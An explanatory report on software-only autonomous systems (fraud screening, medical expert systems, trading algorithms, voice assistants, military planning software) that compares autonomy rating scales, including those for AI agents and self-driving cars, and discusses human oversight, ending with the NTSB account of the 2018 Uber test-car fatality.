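# Autonomy at rest: placing and overseeing expert systems, trading algorithms, voice assistants and command-and-control software

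## What autonomy at rest means

When someone in the United States pays by card, software checks the payment for fraud before the sale goes through. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) reported that in 2015 this software screened more than 1,200 transactions a second, across more than 1.3 billion credit, debit and prepaid cards, and identified fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds. No person could review a payment in that time. The software receives a record of the payment and returns a verdict for the shop or the bank to act on, without doing anything physical itself.

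The study by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, sorted intelligent systems into two categories. Systems with *autonomy at rest* operate in software, and the Board's examples were planning systems and expert advisory systems. Systems with *autonomy in motion*, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, have a presence in the physical world.

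The decision-making part can be much the same in systems at rest and systems in motion. The Defense Science Board wrote that robotics typically adds sensors, actuators (the motors and grippers that move things) and mobility to an intelligent system. An industry practitioner interviewed for *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021) said that software is what makes a robot autonomous, so a pure software system can be autonomous too. The two categories differ in where the decision goes. An autonomous car sends it to the brakes and steering, while a system at rest sends it to a screen, a database or another program.

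### Automated or autonomous

The Defense Science Board defines autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorized entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. Whether a program is autonomous therefore depends partly on how an organization uses it. Two banks could screen payments with the same program. One might let the program block the payments it flags, which delegates the decision to it, while the other might send flagged payments to an analyst, who treats the program's output as advice.

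The Board also required an autonomous system to be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach a goal, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. It classed software that follows prescriptive rules with no room for deviation as automated, not autonomous. A program that rejects every foreign payment above a set amount is therefore automated. A program that checks the payment against the customer's history, and then approves it, asks for a code or blocks the card, comes closer to the standard, though it composes little because its designers wrote the options.

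The card-screening example shows how hard it is to separate autonomous software from automated software. The Defense Science Board listed it among commercial demonstrations of autonomous sensing and decision support, but in the same entry called the software "automated tools". Whether a card company's screening is autonomous or automated depends on how the company built it.

Other writers distinguish autonomy from automation in roughly the same way. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, repeated the Board's condition almost word for word and added that an autonomous system must cope with situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before its deployment. He also noted that no definition of autonomy was universally accepted. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) classed most of what people meet in their cars, homes and factories as automation. But some of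 the practitioners in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* would call a rule-based system autonomous as long as it showed intelligence and autonomy in handling its task.

That last answer is circular as a definition, but it points to a real gap, because a system can meet one half of the Board's account without the other. A trading program with fixed rules composes nothing, yet a firm may let it spend millions of dollars without asking anyone. The program is only automated by the Board's test, but it still holds a good deal of delegated power. Whoever arranges its oversight should care about that delegation at least as much as about how clever the software is.

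The Defense Science Board also cautioned that no machine or person is truly autonomous in the strict sense. Soldiers act under orders and policy, and any machine they use has to do so too. For this reason the Board sometimes preferred to speak of autonomous *capabilities* instead of autonomous systems. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), a book from the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, makes a similar point about employees. An employee with autonomy has some discretion over how to do the job, but still has a job to do, a deadline and a boss. Under the book's working idea of an autonomous system, people can tell the system what to do, what not to do and perhaps why, without having to tell it how.

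"Is this system autonomous?" is therefore a poor question to ask a supplier, because a product may gather data by itself and suggest an action but leave a person to carry it out. For this reason, the more useful rating scales score such functions separately.

### Where the two terms come from

The Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered the study in November 2014, and the Board published it in June 2016. The report divides autonomy into "at rest" and "in motion" without crediting anyone for the terms. Zacharias and colleagues wrote that Craig Fields, the Board's chairman, coined "autonomy in motion" during the study, and they paired it with "autonomy at rest". Their book strictly credits him only with "autonomy in motion", though it is natural to read the credit as covering both phrases.

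The same book put the pair to work on the Air Force's own business. Under autonomy in motion it placed remotely piloted aircraft, crewed cockpits and satellites. Under autonomy at rest it placed cyber operations, command and control together with intelligence gathering, and air traffic control. Its reasons differ from case to case:

- Cyber defences have to respond in less than a millisecond and face many kinds of attack at once, so the book argued for taking the human operator out of the loop.
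- In the air operations center, where staff plan and direct an air campaign, the trouble was slow manual work. Staff followed a fixed procedure, organisational walls divided the information, and much of the available data went unused.
- Air traffic control stood for the many support jobs that need constant human supervision. There the authors hoped for smaller staffs and quicker adaptation when conditions change.

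The book offered these as proposals for what autonomy could do. They also shift the meaning of the terms slightly. Zacharias and colleagues described the in-motion group as centred on platforms, meaning individual aircraft and spacecraft, and the at-rest group as "more pervasive and enterprise-centric". The Defense Science Board's test was whether a system has a physical presence, while the Air Force's was closer to whether it serves one vehicle or a whole organisation. The two tests usually give the same answer.

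Andrei's *Rest, Motion, and Morality* (2018) brought the two terms to a wider readership on the website of MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. Her examples of autonomy at rest were everyday ones, such as web search, forecasting and Amazon's book recommendations. Writers on finance and law mostly discuss the same sort of software without using the term.

### Four families of system

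*Expert systems* apply specialist knowledge to a case and return a conclusion. The Defense Science Board's report gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program for cancer doctors. According to IBM figures cited by the Board, Watson had ingested over 12 million pages of medical content, including more than 200 textbooks and 290 journals. It analyzed a patient's records, which were largely free text, and recommended courses of treatment within 30 seconds. The oncologist then decided what to do with the recommendations. These figures don't measure the quality of the advice, which has to be tested.

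*Trading algorithms* take in market data and put out orders to buy and sell. MacKenzie's *Material Signals* draws on interviews with 194 market participants, 54 of them practitioners of high-frequency trading, and calls the data patterns that influence the algorithms "signals". An exchange's computers match the orders and other firms' algorithms react to the result, so no person may act on the output at all. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading at very high speed, with many orders and very short holding periods. In about 2011, the British Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* attributed over a third of UK share trading by volume to it, and close to three-quarters of US share trading.

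Trading software can fairly be classed as autonomy at rest, although people who write about markets do not use the phrase. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, written by practitioners, counts smart investment software as autonomous and describes it as acting "virtually over non-physical media", which matches the Defense Science Board's category. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists an autonomous trading system in the same table as driverless trains and self-driving cars. However, *Algos vs autonomy*, from the telecoms trade association TM Forum, holds that the vast majority of market algorithms are automated but not highly autonomous. Much trading software therefore seems to have little autonomy, even though it has been delegated a lot of power to act.

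*Voice assistants* take in speech and put out an answer or a command. *Cognitive Computing*, a page from NATO's technology agency, the NCI Agency, describes people using Siri, Cortana or Google Assistant to answer questions, play music and switch things on around the house. Who or what acts on the output depends on the request. The user decides what to do with an answer, but a speaker or lamp responds to a command at once, and for a purchase, a retailer charges a card and sends a parcel. Andrei includes natural language processing in autonomy at rest, and the certification paper's table has a row for a "personal assistant agent".

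*Command-and-control software* takes in intelligence reports, the position and state of forces, and a commander's objectives. It produces a picture of the situation, a proposed plan, a list of targets or an assignment of units to missions. According to the Defense Science Board, planning an air operation often took several days. Staff set objectives and chose general targets, intelligence officers identified particular ones, and the commander weighed the final plan's risk against its value before forces were coordinated and missions flown. Each stage used information fixed at one moment, while software could update the picture continuously and suggest changes to the plan far sooner. The commander and staff act on the software's output, then pilots, gunners and other machines act on their decisions. The Board called this one of the most contentious uses of autonomy and wanted the software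 to be able to justify its recommendations in terms that build commanders' trust.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a system's actions. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop the action in time. The terms are most familiar from the debate over weapons. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, includes Human Rights Watch's typology of how humans command them.

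Writers use "on the loop" to mean different things. In the Defense Science Board's usage, a person in the loop confirms the actions a system was designed to take and refuses those outside its design or operational context. A person on the loop steps in as needed to allow actions outside those limits, so that the force can take advantage of an opportunity. The Board presented this role as a way to get more out of the machine, although most people take the phrase to mean that somebody can stop it. When a supplier or ministry offers a human on the loop, it is worth finding out whether that person can halt the system, extend what it may do, or both.

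Expert advisers start with a person in the loop, because a recommendation does nothing until someone follows it. Card screening cannot work that way. Even if a reviewer needed only ten seconds per payment, 1,200 payments a second would require 12,000 reviewers working at all times, and each customer would still wait a thousand times longer than the software takes. People can set the rules beforehand and study the errors afterwards, but they are out of the loop for each decision. The same person can also have different roles in one system. A trader may approve a strategy, watch it run through the morning and have no part in any individual order.

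Engineers who study how people work with machines also use "out of the loop" to describe a person who has lost track of the situation because a machine is doing the work. Zacharias and colleagues, summarising an earlier Air Force report by Mica Endsley, listed this among the known problems of automation, along with the worse performance that follows when people have to take over. Dramatic cases occurred in the highly automated airliner cockpits of the 1990s. An organisation chart can therefore show a person as on the loop when they are no longer following what the system is doing.

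### Harm without motion

"At rest" describes where the software runs, and software at rest can still do harm. The term can sound reassuring, partly because public worry has focused on machines that can hit someone. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy*, observed that driverless vehicles and autonomous weapons are the most studied examples, but that related issues arise with algorithms that allocate resources or decide who is eligible for a programme. Someone wrongly turned down by such an algorithm may lose an income.

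In *Driverless Finance*, Allen (2020) argued that safety dominates the debate about driverless cars but gets much less attention in the debate about financial algorithms, although a financial collapse could impose enormous costs on society. Her cases included high-frequency trading, automated investment advice and online lending. Her precautionary argument rests on how large the damage could be, so it supports taking care in advance but does not show that a collapse is likely.

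Software at rest usually causes harm through a person or another system. A wrong treatment recommendation injures a patient only if a doctor prescribes the treatment, and a mistaken sell order loses money once an exchange fills it. Amazon, the Defense Science Board's commercial example, uses both kinds of autonomy: a recommendation engine at rest helps sell the goods, and an autonomous packing line and warehouse robots in motion help ship them. A software error in such a chain can set machinery moving. If the error is in a book recommendation, the result is an unwanted parcel. Command-and-control software is part of a similar chain, which runs from a list of targets to aircraft.

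## How to place a software system on the autonomy scale

An autonomy rating describes how much of a job a machine does and how much of it people keep for themselves. The best-known scale dates from 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Researchers have since drawn up others for cars, aircraft, surgical robots and, lately, AI agents. For software at rest, a rating that helps with oversight takes four steps:

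1. List the decisions that the system makes or shapes.
2. Split each decision into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.
3. Rate how much of each part the software does.
4. Write down what the software may do without asking anyone, and separately what it could do if nobody held it back.

Listing the decisions comes first because a single product usually makes several, and people may control some of them completely. A market maker, for example, is a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell a share and earns the small gap between the two prices. When a high-frequency program does this, the firm's staff still choose which shares to trade and how much money to risk, while the program sets each price and cancels each offer. A single rating for the whole trading system would hide that division. A voice assistant's list starts earlier than most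 people expect, because the software has to decide whether anyone spoke to it before it can work out what they want.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank published their scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The list below uses the shorter wording that Sheridan and two colleagues gave the scale in 2000.

1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
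2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. The computer acts, then always tells the person.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
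10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

For oversight, the step from level 5 to level 6 deserves the most attention, because an unanswered suggestion lapses at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. A hospital or headquarters that believes it has bought a level 5 system should therefore check what the software does when the reviewer doesn't respond.

Whether a system belongs at level 6 also depends on how long people have to veto an action. Card-screening software works too fast for a veto to be useful, so in practice it would sit at level 7. From level 7 upwards, nobody can stop the individual action, though somebody may still be able to stop the next one. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what people find out afterwards, which matters a great deal to anyone investigating a mistake.

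### Four functions instead of one

The ten levels mostly describe choosing and acting. They leave out the work that comes before a choice, which is nearly all an expert adviser does. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by dividing a task into four functions and arguing that designers could automate each one to a different degree.

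*Gathering information* covers sensing and registering data. At a low level, the machine might only point a sensor where the operator wants it. At a higher level it sorts or highlights the data, and above that it filters the data, so the operator never sees some of it. *Analysing* covers inference, such as projecting a trend forward or combining many measurements into one value. The ten levels fit *choosing* best. In *carrying out*, the machine replaces the person's hand or voice, as when a photocopier sorts and staples pages as well as copying them.

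Parasuraman and his co-authors were more willing to accept heavy automation of gathering and analysing information, provided it was reliable, than heavy automation of choices where an error would have serious consequences. That advice is sensible, but heavy automation of gathering can still do harm. If command-and-control software hides the reports it scores as irrelevant, it shapes the commander's decision before anyone makes a choice. On the ten levels alone, the same software would rate fairly low because it appears only to give advice.

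### Four worked profiles

The ratings in this table are original to this report and describe a typical arrangement of each kind of system. The column for choosing uses the ten levels. The other functions are rated low, medium or high by how much of the work the software does.

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Carrying out | What it may do, and what it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
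| Watson for Oncology | Low: hospital staff supply the patient's record | High: it reads the record and relates it to medical literature | 3: it offers a few treatments and the doctor picks | Low: the doctor prescribes | It may only recommend. It could place orders if a hospital linked it to its prescribing system |
| High-frequency market maker | High: it takes prices straight from the exchanges | High: it estimates a fair price many times a second | 7: it trades, then reports the trade to the firm | High: it sends and cancels orders | It may trade chosen shares within the firm's limits. It could send any order the exchange would accept |
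| Voice assistant asked to buy something | Medium: the user says what they want and it looks up products | High: it turns speech into a request and matches a product | 5: it proposes one product and waits for a yes | High: it places the order and charges the card | It may buy after a yes. It could buy without one, because the account already holds the card details |
| Planning software in a command centre | High: it draws in reports on forces, weather and targets | High: it works out which units could do which missions in time | 4: it recommends one plan | Low: staff issue the orders | It may only propose. It could send orders itself if the centre connected it to the units |

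A small change in setup can change a rating considerably. If the user of the voice assistant turns off the spoken confirmation, its rating for choosing rises from level 5 to level 7, although the software is the same.

A single number would hide most of this. Suppose low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, with levels 1 to 4 of choosing counted as low. Watson scores 1 for gathering, 3 for analysing, 1 for choosing and 1 for acting, an average of 1.5. The bank software behind a standing order, which pays a landlord the same sum every month, has the same average. The customer fixed the amount and the date, so the software gathers, analyses and chooses almost nothing and scores 1 for each, but it moves the money by itself and scores 3 for acting. An overseer who saw only the average would not know that Watson's reasoning needs testing, or that someone needs to check the standing order's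 instruction and the balance.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) addresses the same problem in a scheme that sorts AI agents into three risk tiers. It scores twelve features from 1 to 3, including reversibility, the reach of a failure and the authority to act, and a 3 on any of them puts the agent in the top tier. Averaging the scores would make an agent with eleven 1s and a single 3 look safe, at about 1.2. Using the highest score prevents that, but a supervisor still can't see from the tier alone which feature determined it, so anyone who uses the tier should keep the twelve scores with it.

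### Automated systems on an autonomy scale

The table shows who does the work, but not whether a system composes and selects its own courses of action, as the Defense Science Board's 2016 definition of autonomy requires.

A market-making program often fails that test. A simple one might take the middle of the current market price, add and subtract a fixed margin, and lower both prices when it holds too many shares. Its designers wrote every step of that formula. A program that learned its pricing from data would have a better claim to autonomy, although it could still only place, change or cancel orders. A medical expert system built from if-then rules is also automated, however expert its conclusions look. Watson selects among treatments, which meets half of the definition, but it composes little if the treatments come from a list.

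Whether a voice assistant counts as autonomous depends on how it is built. An assistant that runs a set ordering routine is automated, while one that searches several shops, compares offers and works through an unfamiliar checkout page is composing a course of action. The planning software has the strongest claim to autonomy of the four, since it clearly composes a plan when it fits units, routes and times together, though it has almost no power to act. The market maker may be the least autonomous by the Board's test, even though it has the most power to act.

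There is a fair case for taking fixed-rule systems off the scale, because engineers can read the rules and work out in advance what the program will do with a given input. They cannot do this so easily with software that generates its own options, so the two kinds need different tests. Stretching the word "autonomous" can also mislead people, because a firm that applies it to a formula makes it sound as if nobody wrote the formula.

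The argument for keeping fixed-rule programs on the scale is that oversight has to follow delegated power. If a trading firm could take a program off the scale by showing that its rules were simple, the systems with the greatest freedom to spend money would get the least attention. Even people who know the rules can't know what inputs they will receive from the market. The Defense Science Board itself once used a wider definition, which easily covers the fixed-rule market maker. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) counted a capability as autonomy if it made an action "automatic" or, within programmed boundaries, self-governing.

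It is better to keep such systems on the scale and label them as automated. The label helps engineers plan tests, and the profile shows supervisors how much the software does unsupervised.

### What a system may do and what it could do

The last column of the table records the difference between what a system can do alone and what it is allowed to do without asking, which most older scales ignore. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a framework on this difference at the oil company ExxonMobil, described in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare software to an employee who can do a task alone but still has to ask first.

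Their framework gives each system two ratings. Capability runs from C1, for software that recognises patterns when called, to C5, for software that could run an operation by itself. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5, with a short description of the person's part at each level:

- A1, "hands on": the person calls the software for each bounded task.
- A2, "instructions on": the software gives advice, and people do everything else.
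- A3, "eyes on": the software acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action or some other safeguard.
- A4, "mind on": people set goals and limits beforehand and do not approve individual steps.
- A5, "mind off": people set policy, and the software decides and acts within it.

Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets the highest level they may consider. They then assess the risk at that level and move down if it is unacceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

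Two of the company's systems show how this works. One finds gaps in the data from drilling sensors, looks for the cause and starts jobs to fill the gaps. It could carry out the whole repair from a general request, which makes it C4, but the company holds it at A3 because a bad repair job can corrupt data further along. The other helps engineers who have about 20,000 written field reports to review each year. It can query databases and run sizing calculations, which makes it C3, but the company limits it to giving advice, at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once a crew has installed it down a well, and there is often no independent record to check the software's answer against.

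Zheng and colleagues also warn against rating only the individual components of a system. Each component of the data-repair system is C3, but the combined system gets a C4 because the components together can diagnose a fault and repair it.

Their paper shows that reviewers can apply the distinction to real software, but not that the method makes systems safer, because it is a company's account of its own practice and gives no figures on errors or accidents. Overseers have reason to watch the gap between the two ratings, because permission is often easy to change. A hospital would have to build a connection before Watson could order drugs, but the owner of a voice assistant may only have to change a setting.

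### Newer scales for AI agents

Interest in autonomy scales has revived because companies now sell "AI agents", programs that use language models to carry out tasks with software tools. The name is a poor guide to how freely a product acts. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the term and treat autonomy as one of five properties for judging an agent.

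Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rate an agent by the role its user plays. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the work and can take over at any point. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who gives advice and direction while the agent leads, and who can ask for changes but may have no way to take control. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

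To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues described one imaginary agent at all five levels. At each level, the agent had the same model, tools and computer, and the user asked for the same help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the agent suggested search terms while the user did the research, and at level 5 it wrote the whole report.

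The scale is easy to use and suits oversight because it puts the person's role first. But Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, which can be another AI agent, so an "approver" might be a second program. Anyone relying on a level 4 rating for a shopping agent or a trading system should make sure that the approver is human.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the levels used for self-driving cars into an autonomy scale from A.0 to A.5 and added three other ratings. Goal complexity and generality describe how hard and how varied an agent's tasks can be. Efficacy describes how much the agent can change its surroundings, from E.0 to E.5. These ratings help distinguish systems with the same autonomy level. For example, they rated both AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software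 tools A.3 for autonomy. But they rated AlphaGo's efficacy E.1 because it can only affect a game, and Claude's E.3 because of its tools.

In one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples, efficacy distinguishes a financial adviser that recommends trades from one that executes trades worth millions. To score efficacy, they sort environments into simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) and physical (the agent handles tangible objects). These categories leave a gap for autonomy at rest, because a market maker sends orders to an exchange's computers and real money changes hands with no person in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the scheme needs refinement and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, which would help here.

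#### Reading the code

Another approach is to look for autonomy in the program itself. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, did this for ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for making agents. Three raters scored the code on five attributes: the actions open to the agent, the environment it runs in, the way its parts interact, the involvement of a person, and how easily someone can monitor it. Some of these are easy to find. For example, AutoGen has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". In the final scores, seven of the ten applications were in the highest category for human involvement, meaning that agents never consult the user, and eight were in the highest category for actions.

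Inspecting code takes little effort and doesn't require running a possibly harmful system, but the reliability of inspection varies. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement. It was lowest, at 0.30, for the actions the software could take, which are what a supervisor most needs to know. Raters agreed less about actions because developers can add their own tools, which a reader of the code may overlook.

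Code also shows little about the quality of human involvement. Even AutoGen's "always" setting can let an agent continue after a delay if the developer has set up an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that requests approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that requests it only after trying several searches, but leave the question open.

Feng and colleagues propose a live test. An evaluator runs the agent on a task with no help, then adds a little more human involvement each round until the agent meets a set standard. The least involvement that works determines the agent's level of autonomy. This would reveal a lot about how people and software interact, but it fits poorly with their own definition, which concerns how much user involvement the designers intended. A bad trading program would fail the first round and get a lower level than a good one,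 even if a firm left both running unattended with the same freedom to act.

### Rating the market maker on two scales

The simple market maker, with its fixed margin around the market price, gets very different ratings under two of these frameworks. On Feng and colleagues' scale it is at the top level, 5. The firm's staff don't approve individual orders, but they watch the results while the program runs and can switch it off. If the program has to ask a trader for permission to resume after a loss, it drops to level 4 at that moment.

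Under Zheng and colleagues' framework, the same program has the lowest capability level, C1, because it reacts to data but does not reason about it or plan. Their table allows a C1 system at most A1, where a person calls the software for each task. In practice the program works at A4, since people set its limits and then leave it to trade. Their framework would therefore rule out this use of the program, which the other framework places at the top.

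The two groups disagree because they ask different questions. Feng and colleagues ask how far the designers left the user out, and they expressly allow for a weak agent that works alone on a simple, well-defined task. Zheng and colleagues limit a system's authority according to its capability. That limit is too strict for narrow software, since it would also rule out an ordinary thermostat. Zheng and colleagues had richer systems in mind, and elsewhere in the paper they too accept that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope. But their limit does reflect a real weakness. A program that cannot reason will not detect that the market has stopped behaving normally, so somebody else has to set and enforce the limits that keep it safe.

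### The case against levels

Some specialists would abandon all such scales. The 2012 Defense Science Board task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies on levels of autonomy and advised the department to stop using the levels. It thought they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and operator work together. It also thought they implied that a machine has one level for a whole mission, whereas a system may need a person's approval for some functions while it performs others alone. According to the task force, programmes that had treated the levels as a plan for development produced machines that had particular functions but did not cope well as a whole.

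The task force wanted designers to set aside levels and ask which tasks fall to the computer and which to people at each rank, from the vehicle operator to the mission commander, and how that division changes during a mission. It also wanted them to consider what the wider organisation gives up for each gain, for instance when a program that plans efficiently leaves staff with a plan they find hard to revise.

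Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods made a similar criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). The myths they listed include the ideas that autonomy has a single dimension, that levels of autonomy give a sound scientific basis for planning development, and that a fully autonomous machine no longer needs to work with people. They separated a machine's ability to look after itself from its freedom from outside control, which is close to the later distinction between capability and permission. The task force had cited Woods's earlier work on how people and machines perform together, so the article is not wholly independent support for the task force.

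The third critic, Paul Scharre, was then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre (2015) argued in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* that people use "autonomy" for three separate things: the machine's relationship to its human controller, its complexity, and the kind of task it performs. A system can be high on one and low on another. A toaster and a land mine are both simple devices that work without human control once someone has activated them, and the land mine is much more dangerous only because of the task it performs.

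These objections are strong against a single number but weaker against a profile, which already allows for a system that analyses alone and acts only with approval. The criticism about missions still applies, however. Staff may have two days to study the planning software's first proposal but four minutes to study a revision once aircraft are in the air, yet both proposals are level 4 on paper. A useful record would have a separate profile for each phase, with a note of who reviews the output, what they can see and how long they have.

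Scharre's argument exposes a bigger omission, which is that the four ratings don't show how much harm a mistake could do. Office software that reorders paper could have the same four ratings as the market maker, because it too can check stock, forecast demand, pick a quantity and send the order, but the worst it could do is order too much paper. The potential harm therefore has to be recorded separately.

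### Putting a profile to use

A profile is most useful for deciding where to put people and tests. If analysis is rated high and the power to act is low, as with Watson, testing should cover the advice and the way doctors use it. If all four functions are rated high, checking individual actions is hopeless, and the people in charge have to set limits before the system starts. If choosing is rated level 5, the checks should focus on the moment of approval, including whether the person who said yes was entitled to spend the money. A high rating for gathering is a reason to ask what the software leaves out.

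A profile does not measure how good the software is. A program that gives good cancer advice has the same ratings as one that gives bad advice. A profile also does not show whether the human check is real, so somebody has to watch the reviewers at work to find out. A doctor who accepts every recommendation within two seconds still counts as the person who chooses. Feng and colleagues list this sort of rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem for agents that ask for approval.

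A profile also goes out of date when the system's tools or surroundings change, as when a supplier connects the cancer adviser to the pharmacy or the voice assistant to a second shop. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that the developer should have to renew the certificate after any such change. An organisation can apply the same rule to its own profiles without waiting for a certifier.

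## What the oversight of self-driving vehicles relies on

Engineers, regulators and crash investigators have worked for years on how people should supervise self-driving cars, and people who supervise other autonomous systems are likely to borrow their methods. Those methods depend on facts about driving, such as that a car can usually stop and that the person in the driver's seat can see the road.

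### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

Engineers and regulators usually describe a self-driving feature by one of six levels from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sets out the levels, which divide three jobs between a person and the software: driving, watching the road, and acting as the *fallback*, which means taking over when the software can't handle a situation.

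| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Software does one, the person does the other | Person | Person | Stated conditions |
| 2, partial automation | Software | Person | Person | Stated conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | Software | Software | Person, when the software asks | Stated conditions |
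| 4, high automation | Software | Software | Software | Stated conditions |
| 5, full automation | Software | Software | Software | Wherever a person could drive |

At level 3 the person may stop watching but must stay ready to take over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a feature that drives in slow, dense traffic on a divided highway and alerts the driver when the traffic clears. An earlier edition of J3016, SAE International (2016), said level 3 software can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after asking the driver to take over. At level 4 nobody has to be ready, so the car may have no driver.

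SAE International assigns a level by the role the designers expect each party to play, not by how well anyone plays it, so a level 2 feature is still level 2 when the driver watches a film while it steers.

J3016 also defines two terms that matter for oversight. The *operating domain* (in full, the "operational design domain") is the set of conditions in which a feature is meant to work. US federal policy in 2016 was that it should cover speed, type of road, geographic area and weather, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state a car should reach to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't continue its trip. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible, as Koopman (2024) points out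 in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

### Five conditions

The SAE levels assign jobs but don't show whether anyone can do them. The list below is this report's own, not SAE's, and is based on what each party would need to do its job.

- **A bounded operating domain.** Engineers can only test a car for conditions that somebody has stated.
- **Visible behaviour.** A driver who has to watch must be able to see that something is going wrong.
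- **Time to intervene.** A driver who has to take over needs long enough to understand the scene and act.
- **A safe state.** Software with no driver behind it needs some way to stop without causing more harm.
- **Harm that can be counted.** A regulator who has to decide whether the cars belong on the road needs crashes per mile, for the cars and for human drivers.

Cars meet all five better than most machines do, but they meet none of them completely.

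### How far a boundary helps

Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, had a clear operating domain in 2018. The company limited them to 45 mph, kept them off highways and ruled out heavy rain and snow. The software would engage only on routes that Uber had already mapped in detail, but it didn't enforce the weather limits, which depended on the operator.

A boundary of this kind controls where a car goes but not what it meets there. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, chooses its service areas carefully, yet The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described its cars, by then in 15 US cities, running into situations the software had no script for. Some of these situations are ordinary. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) reported that federal agencies have been investigating incidents in which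 Waymo cars drove past school buses while pupils were getting on or off. School buses are on those streets every weekday, so they were part of the operating domain whether or not the software handled them properly.

### What a supervisor can see

Drivers do notice trouble for themselves. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of people taking over from driver-assistance systems on real roads and studied 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car, leaving out planned turns and stops. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, they did so before the software disengaged. Many of these drivers were probably reacting to the road or the car's movement, without waiting for the system to disengage.

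The car's movement reveals little about what its software has understood, however. On the night of 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had an operator in the driver's seat, and its software had been in control for about 19 minutes. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** radar detected the woman, and the software classed her as a vehicle.
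- **5.2 to 2.6 seconds:** the software changed its classification repeatedly, between "vehicle", "other" and finally "bicycle". Each change discarded the record of her movement, so the software often treated her as standing still.
- **1.5 seconds:** it classed her as "other" again and planned to steer around her.
- **1.2 seconds:** it recognised that she was in the car's path and that steering around her was no longer possible. It then held back from braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm, and gave the operator no alert.
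- **0.2 seconds:** it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently.
- **0.02 seconds:** the operator turned the wheel, with the car at 39 mph.

For the first three of those seconds the car held a steady 44 to 45 mph, so the operator could not have known from its motion that the software was having trouble. But she could have seen the woman on the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Video showed the operator looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

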